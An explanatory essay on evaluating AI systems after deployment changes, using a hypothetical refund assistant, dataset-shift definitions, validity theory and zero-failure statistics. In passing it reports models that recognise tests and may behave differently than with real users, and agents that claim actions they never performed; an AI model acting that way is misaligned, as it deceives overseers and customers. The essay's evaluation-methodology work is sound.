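# Whether passing behavioural evaluations shows that an AI system has adapted to a changed deployment environment

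## Evaluations, deployment environments and adaptation

A behavioural evaluation gives an AI system inputs or tasks and scores what the system does, without looking at its internals. Companies run these tests before they release a system, and often run them again after a change, such as a new underlying model, a different job for the system, or new groups of users. A system that passes again may have adapted to the change, but the pass could have other explanations, and the score alone usually cannot show whether adaptation is the right one.

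### What a pass consists of

A hypothetical online shop in the United States has an assistant that handles refund requests in English. A customer writes that a kettle is too small and asks for a refund. The assistant looks up the delivery date, checks it against the 30-day refund window on the shop's policy page, and issues or declines the refund. Staff review larger refunds before the shop pays them.

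The shop's first evaluation has 200 cases, each consisting of a customer's message, an order record and the decision that the shop's rules require. A grader is the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Here, the grader is a short program that compares the assistant's decision with the required one. The shop decided beforehand that the assistant passes if it gets at least 95% of the cases right.

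Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who build such tests, calls a test case a "task" and one attempt at it a "trial", and distinguishes the transcript of a conversation from its outcome. A flight-booking agent can tell a customer that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. Similarly, a grader that checks only the chat would miss a refund that the agent confirmed but never issued. Results also vary between trials. By Anthropic's calculation, an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time succeeds in three consecutive trials only about 42% of the time (0.75³), so a shop that requires three successful trials per task is applying a much stricter standard than one that requires a single success.

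*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives a general definition of performance. A system π facing a case μ earns a score R(π, μ), which can vary between attempts, so its performance on the case is the expected score, ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)]. The shop's test estimates the average of ψ over its 200 cases. But the shop cares about the average over the requests that customers will send next month, weighted by how common each request is. Burden argues that evaluation is fundamentally prediction, because anyone who calls a system fit for purpose is forecasting that it will behave acceptably on cases outside the test.

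A forecast based on an evaluation result must specify which cases it covers. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that only a specific inference can be justified, from a particular result to particular unobserved cases under stated conditions, and not a benchmark in general. If the system or its environment changes, the forecast depends on a different inference. The old result remains true of the old system on the old cases, but whether it can be used as a forecast is an open question again.

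### The model, the system and three changes

The model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with its prompts, tools, retrieved data, filters and human review. In the shop example, the system is the network plus the written instructions, the order database, the refund tool, the policy page and the staff who check large refunds. A passing result applies to the whole system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the complete deployed system, including its memory and credentials, as the usual unit of assessment. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural tests for agents, uses a broader unit, the agent in its environment.

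The shop now cuts the refund window from 30 days to 14, replaces the model with a newer one, and opens the assistant to Spanish-speaking customers. The shorter window represents a new deployment context, and the Spanish speakers a new user population. Both change the deployment environment, meaning the users, tasks, tools, rules, data and surrounding software in which the system works. The model update changes only the system. The shop's rules don't require different decisions just because the model is new, so a good result after the update would ordinarily mean that the old behaviour survived, not that the system adapted.

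The rule that sets the refund window is part of the environment, but the policy page where the assistant reads that rule is part of the system, because the system retrieves the page as data. If management shortens the window and nobody edits the page, the environment has changed without any change to the system. The assistant's prompt also contains an easily forgotten worked example, written under the old rule, in which it grants a refund on day 25.

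Some changes may go unrecorded. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one deployed agent, found that performance also changed at times other than the recorded production releases. A log showing no new releases therefore does not establish that last quarter's evaluation is still informative.

### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a system's training or testing and the cases it meets in use. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found at least six names for the idea, some of which other researchers used for something else, and proposed a common set of definitions. In these definitions, x is what the system receives, y is the right answer, and P(x, y) is how often each pairing occurs. A shift occurs when P_old(x, y) ≠ P_new(x, y). P(x, y) can be written as P(y|x)P(x)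 or as P(x|y)P(y), and the forms of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answers to them do not: P_old(x) ≠ P_new(x), while P_old(y|x) = P_new(y|x). Spanish messages are an example, because a customer who asks for a refund on day 9 is owed one whether or not the request is in Spanish.

In prior probability shift, also called label shift, the frequency of outcomes changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same: P_old(y) ≠ P_new(y), while P_old(x|y) = P_new(x|y). Moreno-Torres and colleagues confine this form to problems where y causes x, as a disease causes symptoms. Refund decisions don't fit, because the facts of the order determine the right decision. But if the assistant also tags each returned item as faulty or unwanted, label shift could affect that task. A bad batch of kettles would raise the share of faulty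 items, while customers would describe a leaking kettle just as they did before.

Concept shift is a change in the right answer to the same input. For problems where x determines y, the definition is P_old(y|x) ≠ P_new(y|x) with P_old(x) = P_new(x). *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change of loan policy as a common example, which is nearly the shop's situation. When a customer asks for a refund on day 20, the right decision changes from paying under the old window to declining under the new one, even though the message, the order record and the number of days are the same.

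Concept shift can therefore go unnoticed. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, gives an extreme example in which every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat, while the distribution of pictures stays the same. Nobody could detect this change from the pictures alone. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes the same condition, in which the data without their labels have the same distribution before and after the shift. A shop that monitors incoming messages for anything unusual would find nothing. Its change is also harder to spot than the swapped animals because only the correct decisions for days 15 to 30 are reversed, while requests up to day 14 should still be approved and requests after day 30 should still be refused.

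The evaluation also contains the old answers. If one of the 200 cases is a day-20 request and nobody updates its required decision, the grader will fail an assistant that follows the new rule and pass one that ignores it. Anthropic advises that regression tests, fixed sets of cases that a team reruns after an update to find behaviour that got worse, should have a pass rate of nearly 100%, and treats a decline as a sign that something broke. This advice is sound while the rules stay the same, but after they change, a small drop could be the first sign that the system is following the new rules.

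Whether the shorter window is a concept shift depends on what counts as the input. If x is the customer's message and the order record, it is a concept shift. If x also includes the text of the policy page, the change is a covariate shift, because editing the page changes the input while the relation "do what the page says" stays fixed. The distinction matters in practice because an assistant that looks up the window receives a new input, which it may well handle, while an assistant with "30 days" in its prompt or weights faces a new rule that it has no way to detect.

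The three forms of shift also don't match the shop's three changes one to one. Course notes from the University of Pennsylvania treat changes over time, environment and subgroup as mostly separate from the form of shift. For example, the Spanish-speaking customers mostly bring new inputs, but some of them will write "03/04" to mean the third of April, where the shop's American customers meant the fourth of March, so an old input has a new correct reading. The model update fits none of the three forms, since P(x, y) can stay the same while the function that maps requests to decisions changes.

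Both factors can change at once, as when the shop shortens the window and starts serving Spanish speakers in the same week. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such combinations aside as rarer and, in their view, impossible to solve. They were considering a classifier trained on data from before the shift. The shop has an easier problem because it knows its new rule and can write it down.

### Adaptation and robustness

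Adaptation is a change in behaviour that is caused by a change in the environment and meets the new environment's requirements. Robustness is unchanged behaviour that is still right after the environment changes. Engineers in other fields make a similar distinction. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) calls a system robust if it withstands uncertainty without changing its decisions, behaviours or configuration, and adaptable if it adjusts them as conditions change. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026) defines an "adaptation need" as a condition indicating that a robot should change its behaviour, knowledge, configuration or interpretation of its mission. When the window shrinks to 14 days, a day-20 request creates such a need but a day-9 request does not.

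An assistant can adapt its decisions to a changed rule without learning. One might object that an assistant which always looks up the window never changes, because it follows the same routine and the routine now yields a different decision. This objection succeeds against the claim that the model learned something. Sienicki and Sienicki make a related point with a thermostat, which responds to temperature through a control rule that may never change, so responsiveness is not sufficient evidence of learning. But the shop needs a claim about decisions, and the decision on a day-20 request changed because the shop's rule did.

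Something must still have adjusted, and this can happen in several places. Developers can train the model further on decisions made under the 14-day rule, which changes its weights. The model can respond to the new policy text in its context without any change to its weights. The system can store a note in an external memory and retrieve it in later conversations. An engineer can rewrite the prompt or add a date check to the refund tool. Staff who review refunds can also catch the day-20 cases by hand. Some of these adjustments last longer than others. Text in the context is gone when the conversation ends unless something supplies it again, and new weights are lost when the shop replaces the model. A prompt survives the replacement, but the new model may follow it differently.

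Definitions differ on whether adjustments made by humans count as adaptation. In *Defining System Changeability*, Ross, Rhodes and Hastings (2007) call a system adaptable if the agent of change is inside its boundary and flexible if the agent is outside. The OECD defines AI systems as varying in their "adaptiveness after deployment", and its examples are products that keep evolving in use, such as voice recognition that adjusts to a user's voice. Ackoff's 1971 definition, reproduced in SEBoK's *Adaptability (glossary)*, is broader in another respect because it describes an adaptive system as one that can change itself or its environment when its effectiveness falls short.

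For an evaluation of the whole system, the wide sense of adaptation is probably the practical one, since human review is part of the system and customers do not care who got the decision right. But anyone who claims adaptation in this sense has to say what made the adjustment. "The assistant adapted" may mean that an engineer revised the prompt. Relying on an engineer is a perfectly good way to operate, but it gives no reason to expect an adjustment next time if the engineer is away.

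### Five explanations of a pass

Suppose the assistant passes an evaluation after one of the shop's changes. Any of the following could be the reason.

1. The change did not matter to the task. The new model writes friendlier replies, say, and reads delivery dates exactly as the old one did.
2. The old behaviour is still right. Spanish messages are a real difference in what the assistant receives, but the routine of finding the order and counting the days gives correct decisions for them too. This is robustness, and it can be a matter of luck: Dive into Deep Learning remarks that models sometimes work despite a shift of any of the three forms.
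3. The system adapted. The assistant used to grant day-20 requests and now declines them, because the window is 14 days and some part of the system took that up.
4. The tests never touched what changed. Every case in the set concerns a request on day 3, day 10 or day 45, and an assistant that still works from the 30-day rule gets all of them right.
5. The system responded to being tested. Some models show evaluation awareness, a recognition that they are in a test, which may or may not change what they do; if it does, the assistant could apply the new rule in the test and not with customers.

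Only one of these explanations is that the system adapted. A pass is likely under any of them, so it gives little reason to prefer one over another. Several can also be true at once. If the shop makes all its changes in one week and runs one evaluation at the end, the system might pass because the model update was harmless, its routine can handle Spanish, and no case tested the refund window.

Some of these explanations are reassuring, because the shop often wants robustness, and a change that makes no difference to the task needs no response. But they support different forecasts of what would happen if the shop later cut the window again, to 7 days. If the assistant declined day-20 requests because it read the new number on the policy page, there is some reason to expect that it will read the next number too. If it passed because no case fell between day 15 and day 30, the pass gives no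 reason to expect that it will follow the next change.

Repeating the evaluation or adding more cases of the same kind does not establish whether the system has adapted. A thousand cases give a more precise estimate of the failure rate on such cases than 200 do. But if none of them involves a request between day 15 and day 30, an assistant that still applies the 30-day rule can pass them all.

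## Write down what changed and what is being claimed

After its three changes, the shop has one old result, a pass on 200 English cases under the 30-day rule, and wants to make a claim about future customer requests. Before rerunning the test, it should write down the old evidence and the new claim in the same form and compare them.

### Five fields

Brett Reynolds proposes such a form in *When benchmark inferences do not compose*. It is part of what he calls a projectibility audit, a record of how far someone extends each result and on what evidence. The object is what evaluators test, and the population is the rule that decides which cases count. The conditions are the settings, tools and data the object runs with. The outcome is what the grader records. The period is the time span, including the system version, that a result or claim covers.

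| Field | Old evidence | New claim | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Old model, prompt with the day-25 example, 30-day policy page, refund tool, staff review of large refunds | New model, edited prompt and policy page, same tool and staff review | Results from the new combination |
| Population | 200 English requests chosen for the test | Every refund request next quarter, in English or Spanish | Spanish requests, and a sample of real ones |
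| Conditions | Prepared order records, one message per case | Live order database, conversations of several messages | Runs with follow-up messages and a faithful copy of the database |
| Outcome | Decision matches the 30-day rule | Decision matches the 14-day rule, and the refund tool carries it out | Requests from days 15 to 30 with new required decisions, and a check of the refund records |
| Period | The week of the old test | The three months after the changes | Results from after the changes, and a rule for when to test again |

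The outcome row is the easiest to get wrong, because the shop could summarise both columns as "95% correct decisions" even though the meaning of "correct" has changed. Reynolds warns about shared wording like this, because a benchmark and a law firm may both involve "legal tasks" and still differ in every field. He therefore wants the population field to contain a rule for which cases to include. The label "refund requests" would fit both columns and hide the difference between cases staff picked for a test and whatever requests arrive next quarter.

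The old result may still apply where two entries differ, but somebody has to show that it does, by testing the new cases or giving evidence that the difference is harmless. The shop's changes fall in different rows. The new model changes the object, and the Spanish speakers change the population. The shorter window changes the outcome, and also the object once somebody edits the policy page. Making a separate claim for each change lets the shop keep more of its old work because, by Reynolds's account, an update reopens only the claims whose object, conditions or assumptions it affects. The shop can often reuse its case definitions and scoring procedure, but not the old model's answers as evidence about the new model.

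### Why the form describes a claim

An influential view in educational and psychological measurement, set out by Messick (1994) in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a property of what the scores mean and not of the test. On this view, the shop needs to state its claims even though it already has a test that it trusts. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turns this into a method. Whoever uses a score sets out the steps from the score to the conclusion, states the assumptions behind each step, and gives them more support the more ambitious the conclusion is.

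Two other points from Kane apply to a changed system. Interpretations and uses of a score can change over time, and the evidence they need changes with them. Also, evidence for an interpretation of a score does not by itself justify a use of that score. For example, the shop's old pass might be good evidence that the assistant applied the refund rule, but not enough evidence to justify letting it issue very large refunds without staff review.

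Some theorists reject this view. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, describes a rival approach that places validity in the instrument. *Truth and Evidence in Validity Theory* raises a different objection, that on Kane's definition a false interpretation can have high validity if the evidence for it is strong. Its example is measuring phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that 18th-century chemists thought burning materials released. The objection seems fair, and a well-supported claim about the assistant may still turn out wrong. On any of these views, though, a test that contains 30-day answers is a poor measure of whether the assistant follows a 14-day rule.

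Benchmark designers often leave such arguments out. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers said it did, and the reviewers accepted fairly light evidence, such as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages depend on judgement, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (mean kappa 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without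 peer review.

Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam for students without calculators. Examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. The shop's staff may likewise have written 200 tidy requests, each with one order and one clear date. The review recommends defining what the test covers and excludes, sampling cases that represent the whole task, and checking whether errors come from the task itself or from something incidental, such as the required output format.

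A benchmark's name is also weak evidence of what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and tested whether benchmarks for the same concept rank the models similarly. For safety concepts, the rankings often agreed only weakly. The rankings from one benchmark that its designers present as a measure of bias were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues point out that low agreement doesn't necessarily make either benchmark invalid, since two research groups can reasonably mean different things by the same word. If a vendor tells the shop that the new model scores higher on "safety", the shop still has to ask what the test cases were.

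### Two sound results may not make a chain

The shop will probably use evidence besides its own test. Suppose the new model's developer reports that the model follows written instructions better than the old one, and the shop's records show that staff catch nine in ten of the wrong refunds they review. Staff review only large refunds, so the second finding doesn't apply to small ones, and a manager couldn't rely on the two findings together to predict that very few wrong refunds will get through.

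Reynolds states the general principle as Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁). This means that having enough evidence for each of two inferences does not guarantee enough evidence for the longer inference that chains them together.

He gives two counterexamples, one of which combines two findings that leave a step untested. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when each question comes with the relevant texts. Separately, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos that a research application drafts. These findings don't show that the reviewed memos are nearly always sound, because the application has to find the law itself. Suppose it omits a controlling case from 20% of its memos. The benchmark never tested searching, the lawyers counted only invented citations, and the remaining citations don't show that a case is missing. Both findings would still be true, but a fifth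 of the finished memos would have a serious defect.

In the other counterexample, all five fields match and the prediction still fails. Several systems draft memos on the same requests, and those with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts. Reviewers catch 90% of the defects across all the drafts, but this is an average over systems whose defects differ. The high-scoring systems mostly omit cases, which reviewers tend to miss, while the low-scoring systems mostly invent citations, which reviewers easily spot.

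In a hypothetical example, a strong system and a weak one each draft 1,000 memos, of which 20 from the strong system and 180 from the weak one are defective. Reviewers catch 10 of the 20 and 170 of the 180, for an overall catch rate of 90% (180 of 200). Applying that average to each system would predict that reviewers miss 2 defective memos from the strong system and 18 from the weak one. They actually miss 10 from each, so the strong system has no advantage after review.

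Reynolds expresses the missing condition in terms of probability. Let B be the benchmark score, D whether the draft is defective, and Z whether the final memo is. The prediction needs

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

but the review study supplies only P(Z | D), without B. The substitution is safe if, for a given draft outcome, the benchmark score carries no further information about the final memo. In the invented numbers it carries a lot, since a defect survives review 10% of the time overall but 50% of the time when it comes from the strong system.

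One could object that this is a mismatch after all, because "defect" was too coarse an outcome to record. Reynolds accepts that the classification depends on how finely the evaluators describe the outcome, and treats a finer description as a fix. If they record omitted cases and invented citations separately, comparing the fields exposes the problem. The shop therefore has a reason to log the kind of each error (wrong window, misread date, refund announced but never issued) as well as the total.

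Often the shop can avoid the chain by testing its own system on its own requests. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the shop uses the direct evidence instead of the developer's benchmark, not to confirm it. In his constructed example, a law firm tolerates defects in at most 3% of reviewed memos. It tests 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods, and finds one defective reviewed memo in the first group and 18 in the second. After allowing for sampling error, he counts the claim that the system meets the limit as supported for termination clauses and defeated for notice periods. Any claim about a later version of the system stays unresolved, because nobody has tested one. The firm can act on these results without knowing whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning in general.

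### The legal research tools

Vendors of legal research tools have made an inference of this kind. Their products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a database and passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said that its product avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Both companies reasoned from how their tools work to what the answers will contain, and Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) found in *Hallucination-Free?* that neither had published evidence for that inference.

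The researchers assembled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the main test, so that they could not choose questions based on the results. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 about simple facts, and 22 that contained a false premise. Legal experts graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original label on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

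Lexis+ AI hallucinated on more than one question in six and answered 65% accurately. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI had a similar hallucination rate, but it also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so counting only false answers would have made it look better than it was. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third of the questions. All three did better than GPT-4 without a legal database, so retrieval appeared to help, but the results did not support the claim the vendors had based on it.

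Editing the policy page does not prove that the shop's assistant applies the 14-day refund window. Magesh and colleagues found a comparable error in Ask Practical Law AI. They asked when the "undue burden" standard for judging abortion restrictions applies, and the system described it as current law, although the US Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. The three articles it cited all discuss the reversal. The researchers could not see which passages reached the model, so the fault may lie in the retrieval or in the writing. Either way, the system gave the old rule even though its own sources contained the new one.

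The five fields make the study's limits easy to state. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, so the rates do not estimate how often lawyers get a false answer in ordinary work. They ran the tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a second version of its tool. The results refute a claim that the products tested were free of hallucinations, but they don't measure how today's versions perform.

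### Whether the audit adds anything to Kane

Kane already asks for every assumption between a score and a conclusion, and a complete argument would include the assumptions that connect one step to the next. Reynolds concedes this and says that his principle fills no gap in Kane's theory, but he defends it on practical grounds. Kane writes that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, which assumes that the links connect. In AI, a developer, a vendor and a customer often produce separate studies that someone combines later. Nobody designed the studies to fit together, so somebody has to check whether they do.

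This seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the audit's value an empirical question that nobody has yet settled. Reynolds constructed the results in his worked examples, and he suggests a study that compares evaluators' decisions with and without the audit. He also admits that people can fill in every field and still rely on a poor standard of correctness or miss the difference that matters. For the shop, the audit takes little time, perhaps an afternoon for a five-row table, and the shop can use the table to find the error of scoring against 30-day answers when the rule is 14 days.

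### What must change and what must not

The five fields show where the old evidence no longer applies. To choose test cases, the shop also needs to know what the assistant should do differently, and it can list this for each change.

| Change | Must change | Must stay the same | May vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window cut from 30 days to 14 | Requests from day 15 to day 30: decline instead of approve. The window that the assistant quotes to customers | Approve up to day 14, decline after day 30. Staff review of large refunds | How the assistant words a refusal |
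| New model | Nothing | Every decision under the current rule. A refund that the assistant announces is one it has issued | Tone, length, the order in which it looks things up |
| Spanish-speaking customers | Replies in Spanish. A date such as "03/04" no longer means 4 March by default, so the assistant checks it against the order | The same order facts lead to the same decision in either language | Choice of regional vocabulary |

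Cases under "must stay the same" belong in a regression test. Cases under "must change" need new required decisions before they can be tested. The last column keeps testers from counting a friendlier refusal as a fault or a sign of adaptation.

Some failures should be listed separately, whatever the overall score. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends naming the failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, then fixing and retesting until they are gone. For the shop, one of these might be the assistant announcing a refund it never issued.

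Staff who fill in the table may also find that the shop has no rule for some cases. For example, a customer who bought a kettle under the 30-day promise asks for a refund on day 20, a week after the change. The policy page may not specify which window applies, and no evaluation can score the assistant's decision until someone at the shop decides. If the shop honours the old window for purchases made before the change, the assistant must decline day-20 requests only for later purchases, and for the first few weeks the test needs day-20 requests for both earlier and later purchases.

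### Four claims of increasing strength

The shop still has to say which conclusion it wants to draw from a second pass. The weakest is that testers saw no failure in the particular cases and runs they observed. The grader's records are enough to support that conclusion, but it does not cover how the system will handle customers' requests.

The stronger claim that the assistant is no worse than before requires results from the old and new versions on the same cases. Singapore AISI suggests using prior versions as a reference point where an absolute threshold is hard to set. This works well for the model replacement but badly for the shorter refund window, because an old version that still approves refunds up to day 30 gets every request from day 15 to day 30 wrong under the new rule. A new version that gets one in ten of them right would count as an improvement. The average can also stay the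 same despite new errors, for example if the assistant gets ten more Spanish cases right and ten more English cases wrong.

The shop could instead claim that the assistant makes the right decisions in the new environment. To support this claim, it needs cases that represent its current customers and required decisions that follow its current rules. The claim can be true even if the assistant doesn't use the policy page. Fourteen days is a common refund window, so a new model might produce 14-day decisions from patterns in its training data. Those decisions would become wrong as soon as the shop moved to 7 days.

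The strongest claim is that the assistant answers correctly because it responds to what changed. This implies that it would grant the same day-20 request a refund if the policy page still gave 30 days. To support this claim, testers need discriminating tests, which an assistant still following the old rule would probably fail, and runs in which they change only the rule.

This order reflects how much evidence each claim needs, and a stronger claim does not always include the weaker ones. For example, an assistant that gets 96% of the new requests right may still be worse than its predecessor, which got 99% of the old ones right. The shop should choose its claim before it sees the results because, as Reynolds notes, an evaluator can narrow a failing claim until it passes. For the model replacement, "no worse than before" may be enough if the old version was good enough. For the Spanish-speaking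 customers, the shop needs correct decisions in the new environment, and it hardly matters whether anything inside the assistant adjusted. For the refund window, the shop needs the strongest claim if it expects to change the window again and wants the assistant to follow without further repairs.

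## Work out what an absence of failures supports

When testers see no failures, they can use a short calculation to work out what they can conclude about requests outside the test. Suppose that after its changes, the shop randomly selects 300 of the requests it expects to receive, runs the assistant once on each, and finds no wrong decisions.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the share of such requests that the assistant gets wrong. It gets one request right with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests right with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, evaluators stop taking a failure rate seriously once it would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate still in play solves

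(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an assistant makes no wrong decisions in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 runs, the rule gives 1%, and the exact limit is 0.99%. At that rate the assistant would make about 10,000 wrong decisions in a million conversations, and 300 clean runs are not enough to exclude it.

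Lower rates are even harder to tell from zero. An assistant that errs once in a thousand requests would complete 300 without an error 74% of the time. A perfect score is also only slightly better evidence than a single failure in 300 runs, which would raise the bound only to about 1.6%. By the same method, ten errors in the shop's original 200-case test, which is still a pass at 95%, would leave a failure rate as high as about 8% possible.

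The 95% means that if the true failure rate is above the bound, a clean result turns up less than one time in 20. This doesn't make it 95% probable that the rate is below 1%. To claim that, the shop would need to state what it believed about the assistant before the test, as the work on earlier evidence discussed below does.

### Fewer relevant runs, missed failures and repeated cases

The new refund window changes the right decision only for requests made from day 15 to day 30. If 18 of the 300 runs test such requests, the overall bound is still 1%, but the exact bound for those requests is about 15%. In a million conversations with the same mix, 60,000 would involve such requests, and the assistant could get about 9,000 of them wrong. To bring their bound down to 1%, the shop needs about 300 runs on requests from day 15 to day 30 alone.

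The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a fraction s, each run produces a recorded failure with probability sp, and the bound becomes roughly 3/(sn). A grader that catches 80% of failures raises the overall bound from 0.99% to 1.24%, and the bound for the 18 relevant runs from 15% to 19%.

The 80% in that correction is itself an estimate, so the correction may be too small. Suppose staff give the grader 20 decisions that they know are wrong and it flags 16. Its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 60%, which would raise the overall bound to about 1.7%. The correction also assumes that all failures are equally easy to catch. A grader that reads only the chat misses every refund that the assistant announces but never issues, so a clean result gives no bound on that kind of failure.

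An update can also change the grader's accuracy, because the new version may write in a style that the grader scores differently. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, therefore proposes checking the grader against a more trusted procedure, such as human adjudication, on a separate sample for every candidate update. This seems sensible for the shop, whose assistant will now send refusals in Spanish. However, Lonkar supports the scheme with mathematics and a stylised simulation, and did not try it on a working agent.

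Near-duplicate cases also weaken the bound. Suppose the 300 runs are 60 requests, each tried five times. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same request, the shop has 60 pieces of evidence and a bound of 4.9%. If its answers vary between runs, the repeats add some evidence, and the bound lies between 1% and 4.9%. Much the same applies if the five versions of each request differ only in the customer's name. Without any failures, the shop can't see whether failures cluster, so it can't tell where in this range its bound lies. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a formal way to include doubt about independence in the estimate, but the simplest remedy is to count distinct requests and report that number.

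Cases also stop being good evidence once someone has used them to repair the system. Suppose the first run of 300 cases shows four failures, an engineer edits the prompt until those four pass, and the second run is clean. The 300 cases are no longer a random sample for testing the edited assistant, because the prompt was edited to pass four of them. Lonkar requires a new sample for the modified version, and the zero-failure bound requires one for the same reason.

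### Only the requests that were sampled

These figures apply only to requests drawn in the same way as the test cases. If all 300 test cases were in English, an assistant that mishandles every Spanish request could still have passed them all. No amount of further English testing would lower the bound on the failure rate for Spanish requests.

A change in the proportions of requests can be enough to make the bound invalid. In January, when customers return presents bought weeks earlier, requests from day 15 to day 30 might rise from 6% of the total to 30%. If the error rate on those requests is about 15%, which is possible, they alone would produce an overall failure rate of 4.6%, although the test supported a bound of 1%. The shop can reweight its results if it knows the new mix, but only for groups it has tested.

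Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in one environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, so they could not use results from one to predict reliability in another. The shop is in a slightly better position because it can list how its new requests differ from its old ones, but it still has to test the new ones.

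### Very low failure rates

The rule of three also gives the number of failure-free runs needed to support a given bound on the failure rate. A bound of one failure in 1,000 runs requires about 3,000 of them, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million. Littlewood and Strigini considered systems such as civil aircraft, where the usual requirement was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour.

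They asked what an assessor should expect after a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. If the assessor starts with no useful belief about the failure rate, the probability of getting through a further time t is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half. The formula works about as well for requests. After 300 clean requests, the shop has an even chance that the next 300 will be clean, and a one-in-ten chance that the next 2,700 will be. An assessor who wants even odds of 10⁹ hours without failure must first observe 10⁹ failure-free hours or have other strong evidence. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours must more or less believe it before testing.

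In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate how long testing would take to produce one failure. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for one failure is therefore over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. These figures depend heavily on how often the system receives an input. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time drops from over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second to 16 days for one that receives a single input a month.

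A refund assistant is slow in this sense, and the shop can run thousands of test requests overnight. It also doesn't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as 10⁻⁹ for ordinary wrong decisions. The supply of distinct, realistic requests with correctly specified decisions limits the testing. Butler and Finelli likewise warn that checking the answers can take far longer than producing them.

If the shop cannot accept even rare occurrences of a failure, testing alone will not give enough assurance. Littlewood and Strigini discuss one option, which is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry, under which assessors never assumed that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants relied on separate and redundant safety mechanisms. The shop's equivalent would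 be a date check inside the refund tool that blocks late refunds whatever the assistant decides.

### What past operation adds after a change

The shop may have better evidence than its 300 runs. Perhaps the old assistant handled 50,000 refunds last year and staff found hardly any errors. Discarding that record because the model is new would be wasteful, but it is not obvious how much of it applies to the new model.

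Littlewood and Strigini were wary of applying much of the evidence from one version or project to the next. They note that even a repair to a known fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the program. Gaining confidence in the repaired version requires running it for a long time. A record of successful projects also helps less than people expect. If n earlier projects all succeeded, and the next is a comparable and independent trial, an assessor with no other information should expect it to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer's last eight model updates did no harm, the probability for the ninth is 90%. Even this is probably too high, because it assumes that the ninth update resembles the others, and no one had a good measure of similarity between software products.

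Later work from the same research centre at City, University of London tries to state exactly what an assessor may carry over. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, start from a claim that regulators already use informally. The US Food and Drug Administration offers a simplified approval route for a medical device that is "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the old one. Littlewood and colleagues write the claim as

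P(p_B ≤ p_A) = c

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the old and new systems fail on a random request, and c is the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse.

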